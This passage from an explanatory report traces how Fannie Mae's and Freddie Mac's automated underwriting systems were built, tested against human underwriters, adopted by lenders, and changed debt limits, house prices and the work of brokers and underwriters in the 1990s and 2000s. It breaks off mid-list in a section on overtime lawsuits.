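Suppose our couple from 1990 applied again in 1996, still wanting to borrow $90,000 on a $100,000 house and still paying 38 percent of their income toward debts. Someone at the lender would type the facts about the couple, the loan and the house into a desktop computer, without having to confirm them first. McDonald and colleagues say they built DU to work with "incomplete, unverified and conflicting data", so the income of $4,000 a month might at this point be only what the couple had told the loan officer.

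DU then made two separate recommendations. The credit recommendation covered whether the couple met Fannie Mae's standards for borrowers, and the eligibility recommendation covered whether Fannie Mae would buy that kind of loan. A borrower with excellent credit could fail on eligibility by asking for a larger loan, relative to the value of the house, than the program allowed. A borrower could also ask for an eligible loan but fail on credit.

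The lender still had to collect evidence, and GE's program is the best-documented example from the period of how software handled this. It listed everything the lender and the investor required before closing, such as a credit report, pay stubs, proof of flood insurance for a house in a flood zone, and a special form for energy-efficient homes in New Mexico. As staff entered each document in the electronic file, the program compared it with what the borrower had declared and reported any discrepancy.

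A discrepancy could change the result. If the couple's pay stubs came to $3,600 a month instead of $4,000, their debt payments of $1,520 would take 42 percent of their income. Staff could correct the figure and run the loan again, and GE designed its checker for repeated use as new information arrived. But the software relied on the figures people entered. If a loan officer typed $4,000 and nobody compared it with the pay stubs, the software could work correctly and still base its recommendation on the wrong income.

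LP returned either "accept" or "caution" for a conventional loan, and either "accept" or "refer" for a government-insured loan. Foote and colleagues explain that an accept meant Freddie Mac would buy the loan without analyzing it further. After a caution, the lender could still make and sell the loan, but an underwriter first had to review it and, according to Avery and colleagues, show that compensating factors made the risk acceptable. Like CLUES, LP could approve a borrower's credit, but a person had to make any decision to refuse it.

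Neither result came with a measure of risk, so lenders couldn't tell how close a borrower was to the cutoff. The formula was also secret, and Avery and colleagues were already writing about the "black box" aspect of scoring in 1996. After borrowers and lenders complained, both enterprises released some information in mid-2000 about what their systems considered. Freddie Mac listed 14 factors, of which the three most important were the borrower's equity, the type of loan and the credit scores. DTI was on the list but not in the top three. A real estate journalist reported that the credit score mattered most in DU. The last of DU's ten factors was "payment shock", the difference between the new monthly payment and what the borrower already paid for housing.

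### Three loans on the Gold Measure Worksheet

Freddie Mac did publish the arithmetic of a simpler scorecard, a one-page form for human underwriters issued at about the same time. Freddie Mac called it the Gold Measure Worksheet because it accompanied Affordable Gold, a program started in 1992 for borrowers who could not meet the company's ordinary terms. Affordable Gold allowed debt payments of 38 percent of income, and sometimes 42 percent, compared with the usual guideline of 36 percent. It also accepted smaller down payments and required borrowers to take a money management course.

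The worksheet assigned "risk units" to the features of a loan. These units counted against the borrower, unlike points on a consumer scorecard, so a lower total was better. A loan with 15 units or fewer met Freddie Mac's standards. Foote and colleagues used the worksheet to evaluate three hypothetical 30-year loans on single-family homes.

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTV | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
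| FICO score | Over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | Over 790: −16 |
| DTI | Over 50.5%: +30 | Below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | Fixed: 0 | Fixed: 0 | Adjustable: +6 |
| Total risk units | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Within the limit of 15? | Yes | No | Yes |

Loan A's borrower spends more than half of their income on debts, which adds 30 units. An excellent credit score subtracts 16, and the loan passes with one unit to spare. Loan B's borrower has modest debts and the same down payment, but a credit score of 640 adds 17 units, and nothing else in the file reduces them. Loan C has almost no down payment, a borrower with heavy debts and an interest rate that can rise, but the borrower's credit score and five months of savings bring the total down to exactly 15.

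An underwriter who treated a debt-to-income ratio of 36 percent as a fixed limit would have refused loans A and C but would not have refused B on that basis. The worksheet gives the opposite result for all three loans.

The couple's case is just as clear, even though their DTI of 38 percent falls between the values in the table. Assuming that the penalty never falls as the ratio rises, their debts would add between 0 and 18 units. If they wanted a fixed rate and had two or three months of savings, a credit score over 790 would give them a total of at most 2 units, and they would pass easily. With a score of 640, they would have at least 17 units and fail. Paying off the car would not have changed this, since a score of 640 put them over the limit even with no penalty for debt. In 1990, the underwriter's main question about this file had been an excess of $80 a month in debt payments, whereas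 on the worksheet the credit score alone could decide the result.

With the worksheet, a high DTI no longer ended an application by itself. An underwriter could add it up with everything else, using weights that came from loan records. Foote and colleagues' three loans support this claim, but not their stronger conclusion that the worksheet gave DTI little importance. The difference between a low DTI and one over 50.5 percent is 30 units, nearly as much as the 33 units between the best credit score and a score of 640. The worksheet also kept some sharp cutoffs. If loan C's DTI had been slightly above 50.5 percent, the penalty would have jumped from 18 units to 30 and the loan would have failed by a wide margin.

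### Six months of review against a few hours

Freddie Mac soon had a chance to compare the worksheet with human judgment. In 1995 it bought about 1,000 Affordable Gold mortgages from one major lender, whose underwriters had approved them in 1993 and 1994. Freddie Mac's quality-control staff then found signs that the loans were riskier than its guidelines allowed. Foote and colleagues summarize John Straka's account of what followed, published in the *Journal of Housing Research* in 2000.

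Staff first scored a sample of 700 of the loans on the worksheet, which took a few hours. About half were good enough for Freddie Mac to have bought. Underwriters then reviewed all 1,000 files, which took six months. They also found about half of the loans acceptable, but it was a substantially different half.

Because Freddie Mac already owned the loans, it could track how both the rejected and accepted ones performed, which lenders can rarely do. Over the first three years, loans that had failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that had passed, and fell 30 days behind nine times as often. Straka wrote that the underwriters' ratings did "not much better (if better) than flipping coins". The loans they had rejected performed almost exactly like those they had approved.

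The result is weaker evidence against underwriters than it seems, because the lender's own underwriters had already approved all of these mortgages and had presumably turned away the weakest applicants. The test therefore measured whether underwriters could find the bad loans among those already approved, and it cannot show how well they screened the original applicants. The worksheet, however, was tested on the same loans and still separated the good from the bad.

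### Where LP and the underwriters disagreed

In 2002 Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn published a second comparison on the same loans, this time using LP itself. They ran the old applications through copies of the 1995 and 2000 versions and followed the loans until mid-2001. For each group, they divided the share of loans that fell 90 days behind by the share for the whole sample, so 1.00 means an average group.

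| | Share accepted | Relative delinquency of accepted loans | Relative delinquency of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| LP, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| LP, 2000 version | 87.4% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

The loans that the underwriters accepted did slightly worse than the ones they rejected. The 1995 version of LP accepted fewer loans than the underwriters did, and the loans it accepted became delinquent at about a fifth of the average rate.

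*Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), a conference draft from Freddie Mac, breaks down the results by whether the underwriters and LP agreed. For the 1995 version, the four groups were as follows.

| | Share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| LP accepted, underwriters did not | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Neither accepted | 27.7% | 1.52 |
| Underwriters accepted, LP did not | 27.5% | 1.75 |

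Once LP's result was known, the underwriters' opinion did not help predict how a loan would perform. Loans that LP accepted performed equally well whether the underwriters had approved or rejected them. Among the loans that got a caution, those the underwriters approved did slightly worse than those they rejected, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two methods disagreed on 48 percent of the loans, close to the 50 percent expected if the underwriters had approved half of the files at random.

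The relative figures can be converted into loan counts using a footnote on the statistical model, which equates a 50 percent chance of delinquency with 4.8 times the average. That puts the average at about 10 percent, so about 104 of every 1,000 loans like these would fall 90 days behind. The underwriters would accept 516 of the 1,000, including about 56 of those 104. The 2000 version of LP would accept 874, including about 64 of the 104. It could approve roughly 360 more borrowers than the underwriters, with about eight more serious delinquencies.

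The 2000 version looks less impressive when compared with the 1995 one. The 1995 version would accept 448 loans, of which about 10 would become delinquent. The 2000 version would accept another 426, of which about 54 would become delinquent. The delinquency rate among these additional loans, nearly 13 percent, is worse than the average for a group of loans that Freddie Mac already considered suspect. Gates, Perry and Zorn attributed the rising accept rate to a more accurate tool and to the company's growing experience and confidence. Greater accuracy explains why LP could approve more people than underwriters could at a similar risk. But much of the increase between 1995 and 2000 came from a decision by Freddie Mac's managers to accept riskier loans.

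Freddie Mac had reasons to want a good result. It owned LP, and it had promised Senator Carol Moseley Braun in writing that statistical models would be more accurate than human underwriters and could reduce discrimination. It also chose the loans, and its employees worked with company data that outsiders could not check. *Study Finds Freddie Mac’s Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants*, a report in the trade newsletter Inside Mortgage Finance, said the 2002 study could be pivotal for new class-action lawsuits against both enterprises. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and the gap between 0.21 and 1.04 is too wide for a little favorable treatment to explain. However, the 2000 version had an advantage over the underwriters because Freddie Mac developed it after seeing several more years of loan results.

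A more serious limitation is that the loans came from one lender and one program for borrowers with limited means, and Freddie Mac examined them because it already suspected something was wrong. Underwriters might have done better with ordinary applications, or with loans from a lender with better-organized files.

Gates and colleagues tested LP more widely on mortgages from 1996 and 1997 that Freddie Mac had bought, and followed the loans to the end of 2002. They used the 2002 version of LP to sort the loans into ten equal groups by risk. In low- and moderate-income neighborhoods, 16.1 percent of borrowers in the riskiest tenth fell 90 days behind, compared with 0.095 percent in the safest tenth. The results in other neighborhoods were similar. LP could therefore separate riskier loans from safer ones beyond a single lender's portfolio, though most borrowers even in the riskiest tenth never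 fell that far behind. No underwriters reviewed these loans for comparison, so the evidence that LP beat human judgment comes from the one lender's 1,000 loans.

### Why imitation gave way

A program that perfectly imitated the underwriters in Freddie Mac's test would have sorted those loans in seconds instead of months, but no better than they did. William Makuch, an industry specialist whom Foote and colleagues quote, wrote in 1998 that the rule-based systems had brought speed and consistency, but "by 1995 their accuracy was seriously questioned". The systems' developers had copied manual underwriting without asking whether it was the best way to judge a loan.

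Foote and colleagues call this approach a dead end. That seems too harsh a judgment of CLUES, which met Countrywide's need to process more loans despite a shortage of underwriters. Its weakness became apparent only when people in the industry began to question whether underwriters' decisions were worth copying.

Fannie Mae had also been a leader in writing software that imitated human decisions, until its officials concluded that an underwriting system needed to use what default models had shown. By 1997, McDonald and colleagues were describing DU as a combination of heuristics (rules of thumb) and statistics. Fannie Mae issued at least two major releases a year, so the basis of DU's recommendations would have changed for a lender that used it from 1995 to the end of the decade.

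Subprime lenders, which charged higher rates to borrowers with poor credit, used rule-based software the longest. Straka says their automated systems still relied largely on traditional underwriting rules in the years before the 2008 crisis, long after the rest of the market had switched to statistical models.

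## How did Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector spread, and how did they change lending?

Lenders were slow to adopt Desktop Underwriter (DU) and Loan Prospector (LP) after the pilots of 1994 and the public releases of 1995. In the first half of 1997, they ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through either one. Use rose sharply during the refinancing boom of 1998 and leveled off at around 60 percent in 2001. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan took the yearly figures in the table from the two enterprises' annual reports.

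| Year | Share of Fannie Mae's purchases run through DU | Share of Freddie Mac's purchases run through LP |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Company representatives sometimes gave the trade press higher numbers. In 1999 Freddie Mac said that more than 75 percent of its purchases had gone through LP, while its annual report put the share at 50 percent. Some of these statements may have been projections.

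The number of loans grew much faster than the share. LP assessed 38,248 loans in 1995, 2.07 million in 1998, 8.2 million in 2002 and 9.5 million in 2003, according to Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003* (2004). Much of the later growth came from another refinancing boom. DU and LP had little room left to grow because many of the largest lenders used their own systems, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Automated Underwriting Dominant in 2003, but GSE Systems Gain Little Market Share*.

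Freddie Mac had expected LP's share to reach 80 to 85 percent. But from the late 1990s both enterprises agreed to buy loans that certain large lenders had underwritten with other software. Norwest, for example, agreed to sell only to Freddie Mac in return for permission to use an alternative to LP. The 60 percent figure therefore understates how common automated underwriting had become. Automated underwriting spread later among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Take Hold in Government Market* reports that lenders used an automated system for 29.9 percent of these loans in 2000, and that federal officials expected 40 percent the next year.

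In 2023, lenders used DU or LP to underwrite about two-thirds of all new US mortgages. That figure includes loans that neither enterprise bought, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages in the table.

### Fees, incompatible software and two rival buyers

An LP approval cost a lender about $400 in November 1995. Lenders also had to buy equipment and train staff. Even some of the first users doubted that LP was worth the expense. A representative of InterFirst, part of a bank that had used LP since the pilot, told a trade journal, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective."

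Freddie Mac claimed that LP cut closing costs by $300 to $650 per loan, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, a report from the late 1990s. A lender that had to pay a $400 fee out of those savings would lose $100 on a loan at the bottom of the range and gain $250 on one at the top. Fees may have changed between 1995 and when Freddie Mac made that claim, but the comparison suggests why a lender with enough underwriters might have waited to adopt automated underwriting.

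Lenders also had trouble connecting the software to their other systems, because each enterprise used its own data format. In 1997, industry writers reported that lenders were not making full use of automated underwriting during the loan application, partly because they had not connected it to the software they used later in the process.

The enterprises also refused to accept each other's results. To compare terms from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, a lender had to run the loan through both systems and pay both fees. Most lenders considered this too expensive, so they chose one system or kept underwriting by hand. Fleet Mortgage started with DU largely because it already sold about 60 percent of its loans to Fannie Mae. Choosing a system tied a lender more closely to one buyer, which may have been another reason to delay.

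### What an accept was worth

Refinancing booms made the software more attractive. When applications surged, a lender without it had to find and train more underwriters and then, when the boom ended, either keep paying them or lay them off. One lender that saw no overall saving from LP still thought the systems could lower its costs "in volatile periods". This helps explain why use jumped in 1998.

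Fannie Mae said that automated underwriting had raised productivity by 14 percent since 1995, measuring productivity as the year's lending divided by the number of people employed in mortgage banking. This is weak evidence for the software, because the ratio rises whenever lending grows faster than staff, as it can in a boom. A more concrete benefit was less paperwork. A Fannie Mae vice president told American Banker that for a fifth to a quarter of new loans, lenders now confirmed the borrower's job verbally instead of requiring a pay stub or tax form, as they always had before.

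An accept was also useful for loans a lender planned to keep. Lenders had long treated the enterprises' guidelines as the standard for a sound mortgage, so they could take an accept as a sign that the borrower was prime, meaning a good credit risk. Some lenders ran every application through DU or LP and sent only those that did not pass to their underwriters. Specialized subprime lenders showed little interest at first.

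Another advantage of LP was its secret rules, which rival software could not copy. Any developer could write a program that applied Freddie Mac's published guidelines, but LP's rules were in some respects more generous. If a borrower's debts were too high for the published guidelines, the lender could find out only through LP whether Freddie Mac would buy the loan anyway. A lender without LP risked losing that borrower to a competitor that had it.

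Small lenders could use the same tools, so they no longer needed to develop their own software to compete with Countrywide or Norwest. Competition also became less local. In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, an earlier version of their 2019 paper, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2018) found that out-of-state lenders made between 10 and 20 percent of mortgages in 1990 and about 60 percent by the end of the decade. They attribute this increase to information technology in general, of which automated underwriting was one part.

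### A higher limit on debt

The biggest change for borrowers was that their debt payments could take up a larger share of their income. Manual underwriting usually limited these payments to 36 percent of income, while some Loan Prospector approvals reportedly allowed 72 percent.

The limit determined how much the couple, who earned $4,000 a month and had $440 in car and credit card payments, could spend on a house.

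| Maximum debt-to-income ratio (DTI) | Total monthly debt payments | Left for housing costs |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | $1,440 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $1,560 |
| 72% | $2,880 | $2,440 |

Few borrowers would have wanted a DTI as high as the one in the bottom row. In 2018, the first year with national data, only about 7 percent of mortgage applications had a DTI above 60 percent, and lenders denied most of them. But about 58 percent of applications had a DTI above 36 percent. Under the guidelines of the early 1990s, many of these applicants would have needed an exception from an underwriter.

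The new limits applied to only some borrowers at first. LP initially required other strengths to offset a high ratio, and DU began applying very similar rules only in about 1997. By 1999, both enterprises appear to have been buying high-ratio loans in a much wider range of cases.

How much debt a borrower could carry also came to depend on how the lender assessed the application. In October 2018, Fannie Mae's guide capped monthly debt payments at 36 percent of income for most manually underwritten loans, or up to 45 percent if the borrower met credit score and savings requirements. For loans assessed through DU, the cap was 50 percent. A borrower earning $4,000 a month could therefore have $200 more in monthly debt payments through DU than under the higher manual limit.

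### Separating the new rules from the software

A lender that adopted LP in 1994 began using a computer to assess applications and also began applying Freddie Mac's new statistical rules. If its loans then grew larger, either change could have been the cause. To separate the two effects, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared nine early LP users with 17 early DU users. Both groups adopted new software at about the same time, but DU mostly applied Fannie Mae's old manual guidelines until about 1997. Any difference that emerged between the groups in those years should therefore come from LP's rules.

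The comparison would be misleading if more aggressive lenders had preferred LP, but the main difference between the groups before 1994 was that LP users had sold more of their loans to Freddie Mac. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found similar results when they replaced each lender's actual choice of system with the choice predicted from its main loan buyer in 1992.

They used federal records of about 675,000 home purchase loans made between 1992 and 1996. These records did not include the DTI, so the researchers divided the loan by the borrower's annual income and counted a result above 2.5 as high. They chose this cutoff using an approximate formula, in which the DTI and other debt payments are percentages of income:

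DTI ≈ other debt payments + 11 × (loan / annual income)

The figure of 11 assumes a 30-year loan at 8 percent interest for 80 percent of the home's value, plus typical property taxes and insurance. At that rate, a loan of 2.5 times income takes 27.5 percent of income. Other debts of 8.5 percent, which is fairly high for a recent buyer, bring the total to 36 percent. The measure misses some people with high DTIs, such as the couple, whose DTI is 38 percent but whose $90,000 loan is less than twice their annual income of $48,000.

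Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared loans that had the same type of buyer and were made in the same year to borrowers in the same ZIP code and income group. After 1994, the share of high loans rose about 2 percentage points more at LP users than at DU users, an increase of roughly 10 percent relative to the average share of 22 percent. The average loan grew by about 5 percent of the borrower's annual income, or $2,400 for someone earning $48,000.

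The best evidence that LP's rules caused this comes from loans they should not have affected. Loans sold to Fannie Mae or backed by a federal housing program had to meet other requirements, whatever LP recommended. The share of high loans did not change in this group, but it rose by about 5 percentage points among the rest. If LP users had become more willing to lend in general, the share should have risen in both groups.

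The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimate has shrunk with each revision. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan put the increase in high loans at about 30 percent in a March 2024 draft. They lowered it to 17 percent in *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (2025) and to the current 10 percent in their 2026 revision.

### Four days faster

Automation itself saved little time, although Fannie Mae's developers had hoped to save weeks. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan matched each early user of either system with three similar lenders that were not early users. LP users cut the time from application to closing by 3.6 days, and DU users cut it by 3.0 days. Both saved more time on applications they turned down, 11 days for LP users and 6 for DU users.

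These results cover home purchases, where the buyer and seller often choose a closing date to suit their moves, so a faster credit decision doesn't necessarily bring that date forward. Refinancing involves no move, and Foote and colleagues found that a standard refinance took about two months in the early 1990s but under 30 business days by the end of the decade. Other technology contributed to that decline, but the four-day figure probably understates how much automated underwriting sped up refinancing.

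### House prices near the early LP users

If buyers can borrow more and the number of homes hardly changes, they may bid up prices. To test this, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculated the share of each ZIP code's 1993 mortgages made by the lenders that would soon adopt LP, then followed house prices in 6,426 ZIP codes. Where this share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher, prices rose by an extra 1.8 percent over the next three years.

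Before 1994, prices in these areas had not been rising any faster than elsewhere. Prices did not rise significantly in areas with more early DU users, which suggests that the software alone did not affect prices. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also found no effect when they ran the test on similar lenders that had not adopted LP early.

The result is still surprisingly large. Suppose two areas each had 1,000 new mortgages, and early LP users made 44 more of the loans in one area than in the other. Borrowing an extra 5 percent of income makes a loan of twice the borrower's income 2.5 percent larger. If each of those 44 loans were larger by that much, total lending in the area would be only about 0.1 percent higher. It is hard to see how such a small increase could raise all prices by 1.8 percent.

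Part of the answer may be that LP brought in new buyers as well as larger loans, since early LP users also began denying fewer applications. A few high bids can also raise neighbors' asking prices. But loans from all lenders in the more exposed areas grew by about 4 percent relative to income, far more than the LP users' larger loans could explain directly. Either the effects spread widely from a few lenders or these areas differed in some way the tests did not detect.

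Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also estimated that the gradual adoption of both systems could account for a 16 percent rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005. This assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first few and that local effects add up nationally. Local effects might not add up, because if everyone tries to borrow more and the supply of money to lend stays the same, interest rates rise and reduce demand. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan advise caution about the estimate.

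They also found that house prices in different counties moved together more closely when the counties' lenders used the same system. The effect was small, with a one standard deviation increase in shared LP use raising the correlation between two counties' annual price growth by about 1 percentage point. Shared DU use had a clear effect only when the researchers included the years from 1999 to 2003, after DU had adopted rules like LP's. When many lenders use one system, a change to its rules affects all their customers at about the same time. Manual guidelines also applied nationally, but each lender's underwriters interpreted them in their own way.

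### The disagreement over house prices

Foote and colleagues agree that automated underwriting let people borrow more relative to their incomes, but they disagree that it had much effect on house prices. In their view, a home is worth the rent it could bring in over the years, and easier credit doesn't change that rent. Renters who can now get a mortgage may buy homes that landlords used to rent out, so the supply of homes for sale grows along with demand.

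Their survey data fit this account. In the early 1990s, more homes went from owner-occupied to rented than the reverse, as is normal when older houses become cheap rentals. By 1997–1999 the flow had reversed, and a net 247,000 homes a year went from rented to owner-occupied. Homeownership rose from 64 percent in 1994 to 69 percent in 2004. The increase was especially large among young people who had been to college. They could expect to earn more later, but limits based on their current income had previously held them back.

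Foote and colleagues also looked at prices in poorer neighborhoods, where they expected looser income limits to matter most. From 1996 until 2002, prices there rose no faster than in richer parts of the same cities. They did rise faster after 2002, but also after 2012, when mortgages were hard to get. Foote and colleagues therefore think that buyers turn to cheaper areas whenever housing in general becomes expensive.

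Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this test looks for the wrong pattern. They found that LP increased borrowing at all income levels, which could have raised prices in rich and poor areas alike. They also object that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the systems immediately. The adoption figures support Johnson and Tzur-Ilan on this point, since most of the growth came between 1998 and 2000. The price data that Foote and colleagues used begin in April 1996, so they miss most of the period in which the early LP users are supposed to have raised prices.

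The two sides also disagree about who borrowed more, and the evidence on this is less clear. Foote and colleagues found that during the 1990s mortgages grew more at the lower end of the income distribution. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no significant difference between income groups, but their estimates are imprecise. Their estimate for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers is half that for the highest, a difference of only 1.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4.5. LP could have affected poorer borrowers much more than richer ones, or not at all. The findings also cover different loans. Foote and colleagues studied the whole market, where falling interest rates and government programs for low-income buyers were also changing lending, while Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied 26 lenders over a few years.

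Johnson and Tzur-Ilan have the better test of whether LP's rules raised prices at all, because they compare lenders that had the rules with lenders that did not. Stable relative prices in poor neighborhoods cannot rule out a rise across all neighborhoods. But the conversion of rented homes is a good reason to doubt that a local effect of 1.8 percent grew into a national effect of 16 percent.

The two studies differ less about the boom of the 2000s than about the 1990s. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan claim only that automated underwriting could have contributed to the boom's early stages. The Boston Fed's summary of *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* attributes that decade's larger loans to a rise in house prices that both borrowers and lenders expected to continue. Even so, Foote and colleagues think the technology may have allowed the boom to grow by making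 it easier to borrow and lend on those expectations.

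## What work was left to loan officers and underwriters?

Loan officers and brokers used to collect the documents for a mortgage application before getting a decision. With automated underwriting systems such as Desktop Underwriter (DU) and Loan Prospector (LP), they could get a recommendation soon after taking the application and then collect the documents to support it. Underwriters still made the final decision, but when the software had accepted a loan, they mainly checked the facts behind the recommendation.

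Rocke Andrews, a mortgage broker, describes the work before and after automation in Duke University's oral history *Interview with Rocke Andrews* (2020). He entered the business in about 1987 and had his own brokerage in Tucson, Arizona, from about 1993. One broker's memories can't represent the whole trade, especially so long afterwards. But Andrews also taught other brokers to use LP and twice served as president of their national association, so he knew the standard advice as well as his own habits.

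### The same file before and after

Suppose our couple had gone to Andrews in 1994 for their $90,000 loan. As with every borrower, he would have collected pay stubs, tax returns and written verifications in a thick paper file. He would then have sent it to a wholesaler, a lender that funds loans brought in by brokers. He sent files by overnight courier or drove them across town, and sometimes to Phoenix. After that, he recalled, you would "just keep your fingers crossed that the underwriter was going to like it". The decision depended partly on which underwriter read the file, and he learned it only after doing all the work.

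Underwriters considered the broker's own opinion at this stage. In the mid-1990s they would ask Andrews, "Would you lend this borrower your money?" He usually said yes and gave reasons, such as an improving credit record or an expected raise. An answer like that could have helped our couple, whose debts were slightly over the guideline. By the mid-2000s he was submitting applications from people he would never have lent his own money to, because he assumed the banks and Wall Street knew what they were doing.

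With automated underwriting, Andrews took the couple's details, ordered their credit report, typed the information into a computer and got the result. He then had to document what he had entered and choose the wholesaler whose loans suited the couple best. He described his new role as part document gatherer and part "product expert".

When loan files were on paper, underwriters physically reviewed every one, and it took a broker two to three months to get from the application to the payment for a finished loan (Grant, 2006, *Jump on the bandwagon*). By 2006, Grant wrote, a loan officer could submit an application to an automated system after about 20 minutes and get a list of loan options to discuss with the customer. The appraisal arrived by email two or three days later, the loan officer resubmitted the file for final approval, and the whole process took two to three weeks.

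Grant ran a company that sold credit reports and software to brokers, and he credits automated underwriting with savings that came partly from email and electronic forms. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that early users of the two systems closed home purchases only three or four days sooner. Grant's description of the newer process also omits underwriters, whom lenders still employed to review the files. He may have been describing the process as brokers saw it.

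### Selling, translating and choosing a loan

Much of a loan officer's work had never involved credit decisions. Michael Azzarello, who became a loan officer in the Chicago suburbs in the 1970s, describes the job in Duke University's *Interview with Michael Azzarello, CMB* (2020) as calling on realtors and builders, hoping they would send him their buyers. Andrew Peach, who later managed lending teams at Bank of America, says in Duke University's *Interview with Andrew Peach* (2020) that loan officers there still depended on such referrals. Most of their pay was commission, usually a percentage of the amount lent. Software did not replace these relationships, and a quick approval probably helped a loan officer keep a realtor's business.

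Loan officers also had to turn what borrowers told them into figures the software could use. Andrews found that many customers didn't know whether a question about income meant income before or after tax. Self-employed people would tell him they earned a good living, but their tax returns would show almost no income because they had deducted so many expenses. If he entered what they first told him, the software would assess them on income he could not prove.

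Lenders soon used software for some of the other tasks. Countrywide let its outside brokers and partner lenders use its underwriting system through websites in 2002 and 2003. More than 100,000 people were using it soon afterwards, according to BankTech's *Countrywide Extends Its Automated Underwriting System*. The system gave them a decision within 30 seconds, while an underwriter had once taken up to a week. It also listed the documents each borrower had to provide, which varied with the risk. Scott Berry, the executive in charge, said users needed no training beyond learning to use the site and understand the results. His team was working on a program to pick the best loan for each borrower, because he thought no loan officer could understand every option on the market. That program would have taken over part of the "product expert" role that Andrews describes.

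### Entering only what was needed

In the early 2000s, Freddie Mac flew Andrews in for a week of training on LP so that he could teach other brokers. He taught them that the result was only as good as the information they entered, and told them "don't put in more than you need". They were to fill in the necessary fields and rely on the system's report on the loan, called the "findings", for approvals.

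This advice was practical because a broker had to be able to prove whatever he entered. Suppose the couple's salaries of $4,000 a month were enough for an accept, and one of them also earned $300 a month repairing cars. Adding the $300 would not improve the result, but the broker might have to collect tax returns to prove it. Leaving it out saved everyone time and did the lender no harm, since it made the couple look slightly weaker than they were.

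The same habit was riskier when the missing information was unfavorable. When brokers submitted paper files, they also chose what to emphasize, but an underwriter read the whole file and could notice something nobody had thought to ask about. With the software, a broker who knew that one of the couple expected to lose their job might find no field in which to enter it. Andrews does not describe teaching anyone to hide such facts, and he stressed that brokers had to be able to document and support their data. Still, a broker who followed his advice would stop gathering information once the system accepted the loan.

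Brokers could also try to improve the information before submitting it. Grant's company sold a program that predicted how changes to a credit record would affect the borrower's score. In one example he gives, a borrower's record showed an unpaid $4,500 debt with a collection agency, which the borrower said had been paid. Correcting the balance to zero lowered the score because it made an 18-month-old problem look like recent activity. A loan officer working with a score therefore needed to know how the formula would treat a payment that an underwriter reading the file would probably have counted in the borrower's favor.

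### Brokers who validated their own approvals

One wholesaler, InterFirst, also let Andrews's firm do some of the lender's work. After getting a result from the automated system, the firm could "validate" it by checking that the documents supported the data. It could then close the loan without anyone at InterFirst having to make a separate credit judgment. "It wasn't really underwriting," Andrews said, but in effect he was "acting as the final underwriter".

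In return, the firm had to make sure it did not send InterFirst a bad loan. Andrews said the firm would have to buy back any bad loan it sent. If his firm received 1 percent of the couple's $90,000 loan, it would earn $900. If it then had to buy the loan back and lost 34 percent of the balance in a foreclosure, the average for older Freddie Mac loans with similar down payments, it would lose about $31,000. It would need the fees from 34 other such loans to make up the loss.

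Andrews did not have this authority for most of his loans. He received his fee at closing and rarely heard about the loan again unless something went wrong. InterFirst, Countrywide and Bank of America sent him report cards, typically every quarter, but these measured how smoothly he delivered loans: how many of the loans he had reserved at a given interest rate closed, how often underwriters had to handle his files and how much follow-up the closings needed. Good results brought him better prices and more income. Reports on whether his borrowers were paying came only later.

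The brokerage's owners relied on their processors to catch problems. The loan officers worked mostly on their own but shared the processors, who collected the documents and checked that an approval was based on reliable information. As subprime lending grew, some lenders' representatives bypassed this check. They came into the office, took applications directly from the loan officers and sent back approvals without the brokerage's staff doing the usual work. Andrews and his partners worried about the quality of these loans, but they were so busy that they welcomed the help.

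### Checking accepted loans and judging referred ones

At a lender with its own underwriters, the software usually ran before an underwriter opened the file. Court records describe the sequence at Provident Savings Bank in California. A loan officer or broker helped the borrower choose a loan. A processor ordered a credit check, assembled the documents and ran the application through an automated system, which returned a preliminary decision. An underwriter then verified the information entered into the system and compared it with the guidelines for that type of loan.

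If the system had accepted our couple, the underwriter would mainly have to check the data. Underwriters at Huntington, a bank in Ohio, used worksheets to calculate income from pay stubs and compared each application with the credit report. An underwriter who found a lower income than the application stated could not rely on the system's acceptance. But if the figures were correct, the underwriter no longer had to decide whether a debt-to-income ratio (DTI) of 38 percent was too high for a couple with their credit record, because the system had already weighed the ratio and the credit record together.

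If the system had referred the couple, the underwriter would have checked the same documents and also made the kind of judgment that underwriters made in 1990. For example, Bhutta and colleagues write that an underwriter might overlook a flaw in a borrower's credit history after hearing an adequate explanation. The couple might have shown that their late payments all came from one period of illness.

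This division of work saved lenders a lot of time, but it also changed which applications underwriters judged. In 1990, they had judged strong, average and weak applications. Now they mostly judged those that the software had rated too risky or could not place in a loan program.

### Three courts on what underwriters do

Some of the best descriptions of underwriters' work come from lawsuits over their pay. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires American employers to pay extra for work beyond 40 hours a week, but exempts certain "administrative" employees. To use this exemption when these cases arose, a lender had to prove that its underwriters received a sufficient salary and that their main duty met two conditions:

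- It directly related to the management or general business operations of the lender or its customers.
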